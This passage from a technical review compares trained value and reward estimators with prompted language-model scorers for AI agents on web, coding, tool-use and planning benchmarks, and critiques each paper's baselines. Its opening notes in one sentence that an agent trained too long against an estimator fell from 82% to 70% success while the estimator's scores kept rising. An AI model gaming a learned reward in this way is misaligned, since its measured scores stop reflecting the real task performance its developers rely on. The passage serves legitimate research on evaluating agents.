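Most of the improvement came from training the agent. Selection added 14 games after round 1 but only about four in the other rows. Training against the estimator for too long made the agent worse. In one run, its success rate fell from 82% to 70% while the estimator's scores kept rising. Choudhury trained several estimators on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree when this happened, but all their scores rose.

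The other AgentPRM comes from Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, which appeared at a conference in 2026. It uses a form of temporal-difference learning that blends the estimator's own scores with the final reward R. If γ is 1, the target for step t of an attempt that ends at step T works out as

target = (1 − λ) × Σ λᵏ Q(step t + k) + λ^(T − t) × R

where the sum runs over k from 0 to T − t − 1. Xi and colleagues set λ to 0.95, so a final reward five steps away makes up 77% of the target. In short tasks such as WebShop, which they limited to six steps, the labels therefore come mostly from real results. A second part of the loss penalises errors in the change between one step's score and the next, which they call progress. Leaving it out lowered the results.

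They compared this estimator, AgentPRM, with an outcome reward model and with a simpler step scorer that copies the final reward to each step. In the widest search on WebShop, agents based on Qwen2.5-3B succeeded 76.0% of the time with AgentPRM, 57.0% with the outcome reward model and 54.5% with the simpler scorer. For agents based on the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, widening the search raised the success rate from 30.5% to 62.5% with AgentPRM but lowered it from 19.5% to 8.0% with the outcome reward model. An outcome reward model learns from finished attempts, so it has little basis for choosing among unfinished ones.

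Xi and colleagues also compared their temporal-difference labels with labels from repeated continuations, which required 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many in the grid world BabyAI. When choosing among 64 finished attempts, their method scored 74.0 on WebShop and 94.4 on BabyAI, compared with 72.0 and 93.1 for repeated continuations. These differences are small, and each benchmark had about 100 tasks. The repeated-continuation method also used hard labels with 16 continuations, which give nearly the same label to weak and strong actions. The comparison is good evidence that temporal-difference labels take fewer tokens to produce, but not that they are more accurate than success rates.

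The methods also have different requirements after training. Zhai and colleagues' system and Choudhury's carry out only the chosen action, so they can work in an environment where actions can't be undone. Xi and colleagues' search explores several branches at once, which requires parallel copies of the environment or a way to return to earlier states.

### What the labels cost

In a simulator, collecting labels mainly takes computing time. The tree search by Zhai and colleagues can open 30 × 5 = 150 new branches per task, or about 270,000 over the 1,824 WebShop training tasks, although early stopping reduces this. On a real website, each branch could be a purchase. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents also send emails and delete files, and a program can't undo these actions to try another continuation.

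Training an estimator requires failed attempts as well as successful ones. An agent that succeeds 65% of the time, as Choudhury's did at the start, produces about 3,500 failures in 10,000 attempts. An agent that almost always fails produces too few successes. If an action leads to success 2% of the time, five continuations will all fail in 90% of cases, and the action will get the same label as one that never leads to success. Expert demonstrations help, but someone has to produce them. Choudhury reports that InversePRM's first round beat AgentPRM's with far fewer attempts, though the paper gives the number of attempts behind AgentPRM's result as 10,000 in one place and 70,000 in another.

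Bai and colleagues trained their value estimator on stored attempts, without new interactions. It could then score phone actions that the agent had never carried out. Training the agent to imitate the highest-scoring actions gave a 21.2% relative improvement over the best earlier method. The approach depends on the stored attempts covering enough of what the agent might do.

Oh and colleagues need no labels from the environment. They apply the same probability ratio as Zhai and colleagues to two existing versions of a language model, one from before its general reinforcement learning and one from after. They prove that if the later version is optimal for its training objective, the ratio gives an action's advantage, meaning its Q-value minus the value of the current state. A positive score then means that the action is better than the model's average choice, but the score is still not a probability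 of success.

Across four agent benchmarks, using this score to choose among eight finished attempts raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B from an average of 54.7% to 62.1%. Always choosing a successful attempt when there was one would have raised it to 67.5%. Oh and colleagues chose the best way of combining token scores for each task, which somewhat inflates the result, but they report that using a single fixed way still beat the alternatives they tested. Computing the score requires token probabilities from both versions of the model, which developers of closed models rarely provide.

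## Do trained estimators beat direct scoring in familiar environments?

Few experiments compare how often the choices of a trained estimator and a prompted language model succeed on the same tasks. Papers on trained estimators more often compare them with an agent that makes a single attempt, which shows that selection helps but not that the scorer needs training. Here, an environment counts as familiar if the estimator was trained on attempts in it or in similar environments, such as other code repositories.

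### Choosing among finished attempts

*ARMAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of scorer in ScienceWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out school science experiments. To create training data for the estimator, Llama-3-70B proposed tasks based on situations in the game, and an agent attempted them. Llama then rewrote each task to match what the agent had done, so that even a failed attempt could serve as a good example. If an agent told to boil water only filled a pot, for example, the new task might be to fill a pot. To make a bad example, Llama changed some of the actions so that the attempt should no longer complete the rewritten task. This process produced 4,064 pairs of good and bad attempts without using the game's own rewards.

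Chen and colleagues then used a pairwise loss to train VILA, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, to score each attempt. The direct scorer was Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than 20 times as large and had a few examples in its prompt. Both scored trajectories, so they could read what the game returned after each action. The agent, Phi-3.5-mini, has 3.8 billion parameters and could explore up to ten attempts per task.

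| How the agent chose | Average score |
|---|---|
| Most probable action at each step (greedy) | 9.6 |
| Best-of-N, prompted 70B scorer | 16.0 |
| Best-of-N, trained 3B scorer | 20.0 |
| Tree search, prompted 70B scorer | 26.5 |
| Tree search, trained 3B scorer | 28.3 |

The trained scorer led by 4.0 points in best-of-N but by only 1.8 in tree search. Switching from best-of-N to tree search added 10.5 points with the prompted scorer and 8.3 with the trained one, so the search method mattered more than the scorer. Chen and colleagues give no measure of variation between runs, and a difference of 1.8 points could easily be due to chance.

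The prompted scorer appears only on ScienceWorld's "seen" split. On the "unseen" split, which tests generalisation, there are results for the trained scorer alone.

| Agent | Method | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | Greedy | 9.6 | 6.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Best-of-N, trained scorer | 20.0 | 17.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Tree search, trained scorer | 28.3 | 24.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Greedy | 57.2 | 55.1 |
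| Llama-3.1-70B | Best-of-N, trained scorer | 57.3 | 57.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Tree search, trained scorer | 58.2 | 55.9 |

The small agent kept most of its gain on the unseen split, but a prompted scorer might have kept its gain too. The estimator helped the larger agent little in ScienceWorld but much more in WebShop, where tree search raised the score from 50.4 to 66.8.

Software tasks are easier to label, because a program can run tests on each finished attempt. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time, on about 100,000 labelled attempts from around 170 repositories. The model takes the whole trajectory and the final code change as input, and its score is the probability it gives to "yes" when asked whether the attempt solved the problem. On SWE-bench Verified, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 attempts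 raised success from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max.

These gains are large, but SWE-RM was compared only with other trained models and with scorers that run generated tests, not with a prompted scorer. One of the trained models, the 32-billion-parameter SWE-Gym verifier, was trained on only 2,636 attempts and got 51.2% and 65.4%, no better than a single attempt. It could also read only 32,000 tokens. When Shum and colleagues gave their own model that limit, it could score just 12.5% of the attempts, and its best-of-32 result was 67.4%, compared with 74.4% at 256,000 tokens. Much of SWE-RM's lead over older estimators may therefore come from reading the whole record, which a prompted model with a long enough context could also do.

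The SWE-Gym verifier also shows that accuracy measured across different tasks can be a poor guide to how well a verifier selects attempts. On Qwen3-Coder-Flash's attempts, the SWE-Gym verifier had an AUROC of 0.776 and SWE-RM had 0.783, but the results of their selections differed by almost 11 points.

Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-CRITIX*, compared a trained scorer with a prompted one, both using the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Each scorer read a finished trajectory and judged whether the attempt had succeeded. Training used about 119,000 attempts by a larger Qwen model. For 10,390 of them, GPT-5.5 compared a success and a failure on the same problem and explained what made the difference. The trained scorer first learned to write such explanations, then was trained on the remaining attempts by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the test results.

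Accuracy rose from 57% to 66% after the explanations and to 78% after reinforcement learning. But 66% of the test attempts were successes, so a scorer that always predicted success would also have been 66% accurate. The untrained model nearly did this, correctly rejecting only 51 of 14,704 failures, and its accuracy fell below 66% only because many of its answers were unusable. The fully trained model recognised 85% of successes and 64% of failures, for a balanced accuracy of about 75%. On R2E-Gym, one of the three groups of test problems, its accuracy was 62%, lower than the 68% that always predicting success would have achieved.

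Hu and Chong did not test best-of-N. In their data, 82% of the attempts that the trained model accepted succeeded. If every problem were equally hard, choosing at random among accepted attempts would raise the success rate from 66% to at most 82%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some of the model's apparent skill may come from recognising easy problems.

### Choosing an action before seeing its result

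The trained and prompted scorers discussed so far all received the results of each attempt. *WEB-SHEPHERD* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) tests scoring on the web in a setting closer to plan scoring, where the scorer receives the task, the current page and a proposed next action, but not the page that would follow. It also receives a checklist of subgoals, such as finding the right product and applying a filter, and labels each one complete, in progress or not done.

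Kim and colleagues trained models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on examples of good and bad actions. The good examples were 9,473 actions recorded as human annotators carried out 851 tasks on 50 websites. Language models proposed 30,960 different actions at the same points, and these became the bad examples after rules removed harmless alternatives. In the test, a scorer had to pick the human action from five candidates, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table gives accuracy when every scorer could read the same reference checklist.

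| Scorer | Mind2Web, new tasks | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 40.1% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 46.5% | 53.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 41.6% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 27.5% | 36.2% |
| Web-Shepherd 3B, trained | 80.3% | 85.5% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B, trained | 82.4% | 95.7% |

These margins are far larger than ARMAP's, but the test favours the trained scorer. Every wrong candidate is an action that a language model generated as a plausible next step, and some came from GPT-4o-mini itself. The same models also generated wrong actions for the training data, so Web-Shepherd could learn to recognise their mistakes. For example, the wrong actions in training included more clicks and less scrolling than the human ones. The 8-billion-parameter model did better on WebArena, whose sites were not in its training data, than on Mind2Web. WebArena may be easier,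 since GPT-4o also did better there, but the result suggests that the scorer learned more than facts about particular websites.

The live experiment avoids most of this bias. An agent proposes five actions at each step and carries out the one with the highest score. On the 165 tasks of WebArena-lite, GPT-4o-mini completed 39 alone, 26 when it scored its own proposals without a checklist, 40 when it scored them with one, and 57 when the 8-billion-parameter Web-Shepherd scored them. GPT-4o completed 52 tasks alone, 44 with GPT-4o-mini as the scorer, and 65 with Web-Shepherd.

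Training therefore clearly beat this prompted scorer, by 17 and 21 tasks. But GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025, and Kim and colleagues did not test GPT-4o as the scorer in the live experiment, although it had picked the human action more often than GPT-4o-mini. Cost may be the reason. They estimate that a tree search over all 812 WebArena tasks with GPT-4o would cost about $14,000, and that Web-Shepherd costs roughly a hundredth as much to run.

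Web-Shepherd's training also left gaps. One of its most common mistakes was misjudging what an action would do, such as giving a low score to scrolling when the next part of the page held the answer. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) trained reward models on the same data and gave some of them a prediction of the page each action would lead to. Those models ranked actions better with the predictions, so they had not learned everything useful about consequences from the labelled actions alone.

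### The closest test with 2026 models

*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, October 2026) compares trained and direct scoring in a coding experiment with much newer models. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B (4 billion parameters), scores each action that a coding agent proposes, such as an edit or a command, before the agent carries it out. If the score is below a threshold, the agent proposes alternatives and the small model picks one.

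The trained estimator, Qwen3.5-4B, learned from results that it would not see when scoring new actions. Zou and colleagues took 6,000 steps from successful attempts and had weaker and stronger models propose different actions at each step. They ran those actions and recorded the results. GPT-5.6 then scored each action with its result in view, and Qwen3.5-4B learned to predict both the result and the score from the action without seeing either. The table shows how often agents succeeded across the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

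| Scorer | When it scores alternatives | MiniMax-M2.7 agent | DeepSeek-V4-Flash agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 75.47% | 72.60% |
| The agent's own model | Every step | 75.27% | 72.67% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | Every step | 76.40% | 72.53% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | Steps it scores low | 76.93% | 73.60% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained | Steps it scores low | 77.20% | 74.27% |

The trained scorer beat the agent's own model by 1.9 and 1.6 points, but the two also differ in when they score. When the method was the same, training the small model added 0.27 points for one agent and 0.67 for the other, or about one and three tasks out of 500. The standard deviations for these results range from about 0.35 to 1.9 points, so neither difference is reliable. Zou and colleagues also chose the threshold for the MiniMax agent using 202 of the tasks, which may inflate the results for both versions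 of the small scorer.

On those 202 tasks, different models chose among the alternatives while a trained Qwen3.5-4B decided when to request them. With a threshold of 0.2, the success rate was 73.27% when MiniMax-M2.7 chose and 71.95% when the trained small model did. With a threshold of 0.3, the rates were 72.61% and 71.95%. The larger prompted model was slightly ahead at both thresholds, but again by less than the variation between runs.

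Training may have helped more with deciding when to look for alternatives. When MiniMax-M2.7 chose among the alternatives, using the trained small model instead of the untrained one to decide when to look for them raised success by 2.2 to 2.5 points. But when the trained model scored alternatives at every step, success fell to 67.16%, below the 68.48% the agent achieved without a scorer. Zou and colleagues suggest this drop occurred because the training actions came from several models, with near-duplicates removed, whereas one agent's proposals might differ only slightly. An estimator trained in an environment can therefore still struggle to rank the actions an agent proposes there.

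Direct scoring of finished attempts did about as well as the trained action scorer for one of the agents. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 74.30% of the time when it made three attempts and used the LLM-as-a-Verifier method to choose among them, compared with 74.27% with the trained scorer. Making and scoring the three attempts cost 4.19 times as much as a single attempt, while the trained scorer added only 13% to the cost, excluding the cost of running the small model. For MiniMax-M2.7, choosing among finished attempts gave a success rate of 75.85%, 1.35 points below the trained scorer.

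### How weak were the prompted scorers?

The main objection to claims for trained estimators is that many of these estimators beat prompted models that were small, old or barely able to do the job. Examples include the untrained Qwen3 that rejected almost no failed attempts, and GPT-4o-mini, which without a checklist picked the human action on WebArena 5.8% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing.

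*Tracelift*, a method for training models to plan, provides a third case, and its logs reveal what went wrong. In Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, a planner writes its reasoning about a problem, and a second model with fixed weights, the executor, turns that reasoning into code or a mathematical answer. A trained scorer reads the problem and the reasoning but not the result. Unlike the other scores in this comparison, this one is a training reward for the planner and does not choose among plans. The reward is

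reward = 0.5 × test result + 0.5 × score × uplift

where uplift is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it. Suppose the executor succeeds in one of three tries without the reasoning and in all three with it, so the uplift is 0.67. If the final answer passes and the score is 0.9, the reward is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

The scorer learned from 6,000 problems, each with one good piece of reasoning and several copies into which a language model had inserted a mistake. Han and colleagues then replaced this scorer with a prompted Qwen2.5-7B that used the same criteria. They trained a 7-billion-parameter planner with rewards from each scorer and tested it on four coding benchmarks.

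| Reward for the planner | Coding success |
|---|---|
| No further training | 50.49% |
| Test results only | 52.28% |
| Tests, uplift and prompted judge | 51.54% |
| Tests, uplift and trained scorer | 54.89% |
| Tests and trained scorer, without uplift | 51.55% |

The trained scorer led the prompted judge by 3.35 points, or about 41 of 1,228 test items. But the judge gave a perfect score to 573 of the 600 pieces of reasoning in the log, so its score was nearly constant. The experiment shows that a useful score beats almost no score, but it is weak evidence of what a better judge could do. The case for training is also limited, because without the measured uplift (last row), the planner did worse with the trained scorer than with test results alone. Han and colleagues suggest that reasoning can read well and still fail to help the executor.

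None of these experiments used a 2026 frontier model as the direct scorer. The closest were MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, neither of which is among the strongest models available. Hu and Chong list a comparison with frontier models as future work. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 only helped prepare training data, by supplying successful attempts, explanations or scores. Stronger prompted scorers could narrow or reverse the gap. LLM-as-a-Verifier, for example, outscored trained robot reward models.

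### How much does the environment data add?

Whether a trained estimator beats direct scoring depends on how much data it was trained on. In ScienceWorld, best-of-N with the small agent scored 20.0 when the estimator had trained on all 4,064 pairs, 17.9 with a fifth of them, and 13.9 with a twenty-fifth, or about 160 pairs. Prompting Llama-3.1-70B as the scorer gave 16.0, which beat only the estimator trained on the smallest set. Similarly, Shum and colleagues found that coding estimators trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts could make worse choices as the number of candidates grew, while those trained on more than 20,000 generally improved.

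Other training decisions mattered about as much as the choice between training and prompting. ARMAP's score fell from 20.0 to 16.7 when LLaVA-13B replaced VILA, and to 17.7 when the estimator was trained on labels of each attempt as good or bad instead of on comparisons between pairs. With Llama-3.1-70B as the agent, selecting attempts with these two versions scored 44.3 and 47.2, worse than the 53.9 from a single random attempt.

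An estimator may gain a real advantage from training without learning anything the prompted model didn't know. In ARMAP, a 3-billion-parameter estimator learned from tasks and bad examples written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama, then scored attempts better than a Llama of that same size. The observations in the training records came from ScienceWorld, but Llama had those too when it scored. The estimator's advantage may have come from practice at telling thousands of similar attempts apart. In SWE-Verifier, by contrast, the labels included information about results that the scorer would not see, which is closer to what environment data should add.

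Comparing a prompted scorer's gain with the trained scorer's gain on the same tasks roughly separates the two contributions. The gains below are relative to the same agent without a scorer.

| Experiment | Gain with prompted scorer | Gain with trained scorer | Prompted gain as share of trained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMAP, best-of-N | 6.4 | 10.4 | 62% |
| ARMAP, tree search | 16.9 | 18.7 | 90% |
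| Web-Shepherd, GPT-4o-mini agent | 0.6 | 10.9 | 6% |
| SWE-Verifier, MiniMax agent | 1.46 | 1.73 | 84% |
| SWE-Verifier, DeepSeek agent | 1.00 | 1.67 | 60% |

Where the prompted scorer was reasonably capable, it achieved 60% to 90% of the trained scorer's gain without training. The coding figures are uncertain because the gains are small. The web was the only setting where nearly all of the improvement depended on training, and the prompted scorer there was GPT-4o-mini. Weak baselines therefore explain a good deal of the largest reported advantages, although nobody has measured how much of Web-Shepherd's lead a stronger model would remove. The evidence for training on environment data is strongest when the goal is a small, cheap scorer. We don't yet know whether such training would improve on a frontier model's direct scoring in a familiar environment. One direct test would be to have SWE-Verifier's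 teacher, GPT-5.6, score the same actions without seeing their results.

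## Do trained estimators still work in unfamiliar environments?

A trained estimator learns from a limited set of attempts, and an agent will eventually meet a situation that none of them includes. Pan and colleagues point out that a reward model takes a sequence of tokens as input, so even a slight rewording produces an input that probably wasn't in its training data. The model then has to extrapolate, which may be why its scores can shift considerably when only the phrasing changes.

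Researchers use "out-of-distribution" for changes of very different sizes, as the locked-door task shows.

| What changes | Example | What the estimator learned before |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Fetch the box" instead of "pick up the box" | Still true |
| Objects or layout | A purple box, or a key in another corner | Still true, if it learned a rule and not a colour |
| Length | Four locked doors in a row | Still true, but needed more often |
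| Tools | A new action that throws the key | Incomplete |
| Whole environment | A shopping website | Mostly irrelevant |

In the first three rows, the transition function stays the same, so an estimator fails only if it learned something narrower than the environment's rules. In the last two rows, the rules are new, and the estimator may have no more information about them than a direct scorer has.

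Rewording the instructions seems to do little harm when the scorer is a fairly large language model. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters and used it to choose the best of five attempts in ALFWorld, one of its training environments. The agent succeeded 54.5% of the time with the original instructions and between 48.5% and 54.5% of the time with five altered versions. Two agents fine-tuned on ALFWorld fell from 61.9% and 67.2% to 5.9% and 1.5% under the worst alteration. But the agent guided by the reward model was an ordinary Llama-3-8B without such fine-tuning, so some of the stability may come from the agent rather than the reward model.

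### SayCanPay: new objects and longer plans

Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt (2023), in *SayCanPay*, tested changes in objects and length together. Their system writes a complete plan before the agent moves and gets no feedback from the environment, so it scores plans in the strict sense. At each step a language model proposes several actions, usually six, and three scores decide between them:

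- Say is the language model's own probability for the action's wording, a simple form of direct scoring.
- Can is a trained estimate of whether the action's preconditions hold.
- Pay is a trained estimate of how far the action leads towards the goal.

The combined score is

score = log(Say × Can × Pay)

Hazra and colleagues built Can and Pay on BERT, a small language model from 2018. Both learned from demonstrations by a planning program, 400 for the grid world BabyAI and about 800 for each of the other tasks. Can learned by comparing the action a in a demonstration with two negative examples, a′ from another moment in the same demonstration and a″ from a different one:

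loss = −log(Can(a) / (Can(a) + Can(a′) + Can(a″)))

If Can gives 0.8 to the demonstrated action and 0.1 to each of the other two, the loss is 0.22. If it gives all three the same score, the loss is 1.10. These labels only approximate feasibility, because an action from later in the demonstration counts as a negative example even if it is already possible.

The Pay model was trained by regression. The last action of a demonstration has a target of 1, the one before it δ, the one before that δ², and so on, with δ between 0 and 1. Actions from other demonstrations have a target of 0. One published example is almost the same as the locked-door task. After the agent has taken a key, opened a door and dropped the key, the target is 0.6 for picking up the right box and 0 for picking up the wrong one.

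The table shows the number of tasks solved out of 100 with Say alone, with Say and Can, and with Say, Can and Pay together. Greedy search keeps only the best action at each step, while beam search keeps the three best unfinished plans. Vicuna is a language model with 13 billion parameters, and Flan-T5 is one with 11 billion. The changed VirtualHome test had only 20 tasks.

| Task | Language model | Greedy, familiar | Greedy, changed | Beam, familiar | Beam, changed |
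|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | Vicuna | 62, 81, 88 | 1, 4, 12 | 72, 94, 94 | 9, 12, 10 |
| BabyAI | Flan-T5 | 0, 30, 36 | 1, 28, 28 | 1, 36, 30 | 1, 15, 28 |
| Blocks in bowls | Vicuna | 51, 52, 54 | 30, 10, 6 | 52, 52, 56 | 30, 10, 6 |
| Blocks in bowls | Flan-T5 | 96, 96, 96 | 94, 26, 18 | 98, 98, 98 | 96, 22, 24 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Vicuna | 48, 48, 50 | 30, 18, 18 | 54, 68, 70 | 27, 34, 34 |
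| Tower of Hanoi | Flan-T5 | 30, 39, 42 | 22, 18, 16 | 38, 50, 50 | 26, 26, 26 |
| VirtualHome | Vicuna | 32, 49, 52 | 2, 3, 3 of 20 | 48, 52, 53 | 5, 5, 5 of 20 |
| VirtualHome | Flan-T5 | 0, 30, 48 | 0, 0, 3 of 20 | 30, 41, 50 | 1, 3, 5 of 20 |

On familiar tasks, the trained scores nearly always helped or made no difference. They also made plans shorter. On a separate set of 100 Tower of Hanoi tasks, using Vicuna with greedy search, they raised the number of plans that reached the goal and were as short as the expert's from 24 to 58.

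The changed tests had new block and bowl colours, more blocks or disks, extra objects and rooms in BabyAI, and new household tasks in VirtualHome. In the block task, adding the trained scores, Can and Pay, to Flan-T5 cut successes from 94 to 18. Scorers that gave every action the same score would have left successes at 94, so Can and Pay must have given low scores to right actions. For example, suppose Say gives the right action 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2, but Can gives them 0.1 and 0.6 because a colour is unfamiliar. The products are 0.07 and 0.12, so the wrong action scores higher.

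Such errors compound over a plan. If the trained scores overturn a right choice at 24% of steps, 0.76⁶ = 19% of good six-step plans keep every right choice, which roughly matches the fall from 94 to 18.

The effect of the trained scores also depends on how good the choices were without them. Flan-T5 almost always solved the block task by itself, so adding the scores could hurt much more than it could help. In the changed BabyAI tasks it solved only 1 of 100, and the same kind of scorer raised that to 28. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Vicuna solved only 30 of the changed block tasks without the trained scores and still fell to 6 with them. Can and Pay may have been weak on the block task even before it was changed. When Hazra and colleagues replaced Vicuna with a proposer that always included the right action and two distractors, greedy search with all three scores solved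 92 familiar BabyAI tasks but only 75 familiar block tasks.

Hazra and colleagues hypothesise that the failure occurred because Can and Pay did not generalise to new data in some environments, a weakness they regard as inherent to deep learning. They suggest either using large language models for these scores, since such models generalise better than BERT, or comparing the current plan with stored successful plans.

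### ToolPRMBench: new tools

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests scorers on agents that call software tools. It has 984 cases, built from four existing benchmarks. Each case contains the history so far, descriptions of the tools, a correct next action and a plausible wrong one. The scorer picks one of the two actions, so random guessing is right half the time.

The wrong actions came from two procedures. In the first, a model followed a reference solution up to some step and then proposed its own next action. If that action differed in substance from the reference, it was used as the wrong one. Li and colleagues used the second procedure for the interactive benchmarks BFCL and ToolSandbox. An agent worked freely from the start, and when it failed, a language model located the first mistake and wrote a correction. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 then voted on whether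 the supposedly correct action was better, and people checked some of the split votes. The result agreed with human judgment 96% of the time in a sample of 100 cases.

One BFCL case resembles the carrying rule. The user asks to copy some files into a folder, but the copy command works only on items in the current directory. The correct action is to change directory first, whereas the wrong one calls the copy command with longer file paths.

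Li and colleagues trained three estimators, all based on Qwen3-4B, on part of the BFCL and ToolSandbox cases. The first learned to output the right choice. The second learned to write out reasoning from GPT-5-mini before the choice. The third was trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model answers the same case several times with its own reasoning and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. They did not train the estimators on GTA or ToolTalk, which have different tools.

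| Scorer | BFCL | ToolSandbox | GTA (new) | ToolTalk (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 44.1% | 83.7% | 87.3% | 82.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 45.9% | 70.0% | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 40.8% | 75.3% | 90.1% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 30.1% | 37.8% | 63.5% | 66.2% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B, trained on websites | 37.5% | 43.4% | 52.0% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on mathematics | 36.9% | 67.0% | 29.7% | 69.4% |
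| Llemma-7B, trained on mathematics | 45.0% | 60.8% | 41.5% | 64.1% |
| Math-Shepherd, trained on mathematics | 53.0% | 57.7% | 59.3% | 33.6% |
| Trained on tools, choice only | 47.7% | 77.7% | 38.1% | 65.1% |
| Trained on tools, written reasoning | 57.7% | 83.0% | 55.1% | 56.9% |
| Trained on tools, reinforcement learning | 86.4% | 70.0% | 84.7% | 73.3% |

Estimators trained for mathematics or websites averaged 49% to 53% across the four benchmarks, no better than guessing. The 8-billion-parameter version of Web-Shepherd averaged 49.2%, slightly below the 53.7% of Qwen3-8B, the model it was trained from. Some of that loss may come from the format, since Web-Shepherd was trained to work through a checklist.

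Supervised training on tools did not carry over either. On GTA and ToolTalk together, untrained Qwen3-4B was right 64.9% of the time. Training on choices alone lowered this to 51.6%, and training on written reasoning to 56.0%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 79.0%. Li and colleagues suggest that supervised training teaches patterns particular to its data, while reinforcement learning produces more robust criteria. This is plausible, because the estimator trained by reinforcement learning had to find reasoning that led to right answers and didn't have to keep a teacher's phrasing. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Li and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as refining the supervised model, but they also state that they built every version on Qwen3-4B, so it isn't clear whether this estimator had supervised training first.

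They also report that this estimator beat the large prompted models, averaging 78.6% against their 73.2% to 75.1%. Its lead comes entirely from BFCL, which it was trained on. On the new tools, all three prompted models beat it, scoring 84.9% to 92.3%. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 helped filter the cases, which could have inflated their scores, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did not.

Oddly, every prompted model chose the wrong action more often than the right one on BFCL, although two of them had also voted on the labels. Agreeing that a named action is better may be easier than picking it unaided. The result is also consistent with the bias towards actions that skip a necessary preparation, as in the copying example. When Li and colleagues used several of these scorers to choose among eight candidates, the scorers with an accuracy below 50% often made the agent perform worse than it did without them.

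### WebArbiter: new web environments

*WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained an estimator on about 30,000 pairs of actions from Mind2Web, the collection also behind Web-Shepherd. The estimator reads the task, the current page, the history and two proposed actions with the agent's reasons for them, but not the page each action would lead to. It then summarises the page, writes criteria specific to the decision (called "principles" in the paper), compares the actions by those criteria and names the better one. The estimator first learned to imitate 10,000 such judgments by OpenAI's o3, then was trained by reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs.

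The test has 1,150 decisions, each with one right action and four wrong ones. A scorer gets a decision right only if it ranks the right action above all four wrong ones. The test covers Mind2Web, WebArena, AssistantBench (open-ended tasks on real websites) and WorkArena (office software).

| Scorer | Mind2Web | WebArena | AssistantBench | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 62.4% | 71.6% | 63.3% | 64.6% |
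| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 50.9% | 56.7% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 39.2% | 42.8% | 53.3% | 35.9% |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 73.7% | 43.9% | 30.0% | 25.5% |
| WebArbiter 7B | 89.5% | 68.7% | 70.0% | 70.2% |

Averaged over the four columns, WebArbiter beats GPT-5 by 9.1 points, but three quarters of that lead comes from Mind2Web. In the three new environments combined, WebArbiter chose correctly in about 308 of 443 decisions (69.5%) and GPT-5 in about 300 (67.7%). Matching GPT-5 is still useful, because WebArbiter has only 7 billion parameters and is much cheaper to run.

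Mind2Web is only loosely "familiar" here, since 565 of its 707 decisions come from parts of the benchmark meant to test new websites or subject areas. WebArbiter did very well on the whole set, so a new site from the same collection seems to be a much smaller change than a new benchmark, which can differ in its tasks, page format and source of right answers.

Web-Shepherd scored 43.9% on WebArena in the newer test, far below the 95.7% its developers measured there. Their test gave it a reference checklist for each task, which may account for much of the difference. The newer test also has more tasks and includes wrong actions from a wider range of models. The 95.7% now looks like poor evidence that Web-Shepherd generalizes to new sites.

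Zhang and colleagues also tested WebArbiter on live tasks from WebArena-lite, where it scored five proposed actions at each step. With WebArbiter scoring, the average success rate over five kinds of site was 40.5% when GPT-4o-mini was the agent and 47.0% when GPT-4o was. The corresponding rates were 24.5% and 33.0% with GPT-4o-mini scoring, and 34.3% and 40.7% with Web-Shepherd scoring, according to results its developers had published. Judging from the published percentages, WebArbiter ran on 155 tasks and Web-Shepherd on 165. If the ten missing tasks are counted as failures, WebArbiter still leads Web-Shepherd by six tasks with one agent and seven with the other. GPT-5 did not score any live tasks, so its comparison with WebArbiter, the most important one for direct scoring, is available only for the fixed decisions.

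### Whole new environments, with the results in view

A scorer that reads finished attempts should work better in a new environment, because the record shows what each action did. Xia and colleagues trained their reward model to predict values from tree searches in WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, then used it in six environments that were not in its training data. They compared it with the same base model, Llama-3-8B, prompted to pick the best attempt. The table gives average scores for the agent's single greedy attempt and for the best of five.

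| Environment | Single attempt | Prompted scorer | Trained scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three training environments, average | 52.5 | 48.0 | 60.1 |
| BabyAI | 52.1 | 58.3 | 70.6 |
| Jericho (text adventures) | 22.5 | 20.3 | 30.0 |
| PDDL puzzles | 37.7 | 22.9 | 33.3 |
| Maze | 52.0 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| Tools for looking things up | 76.1 | 83.1 | 82.1 |
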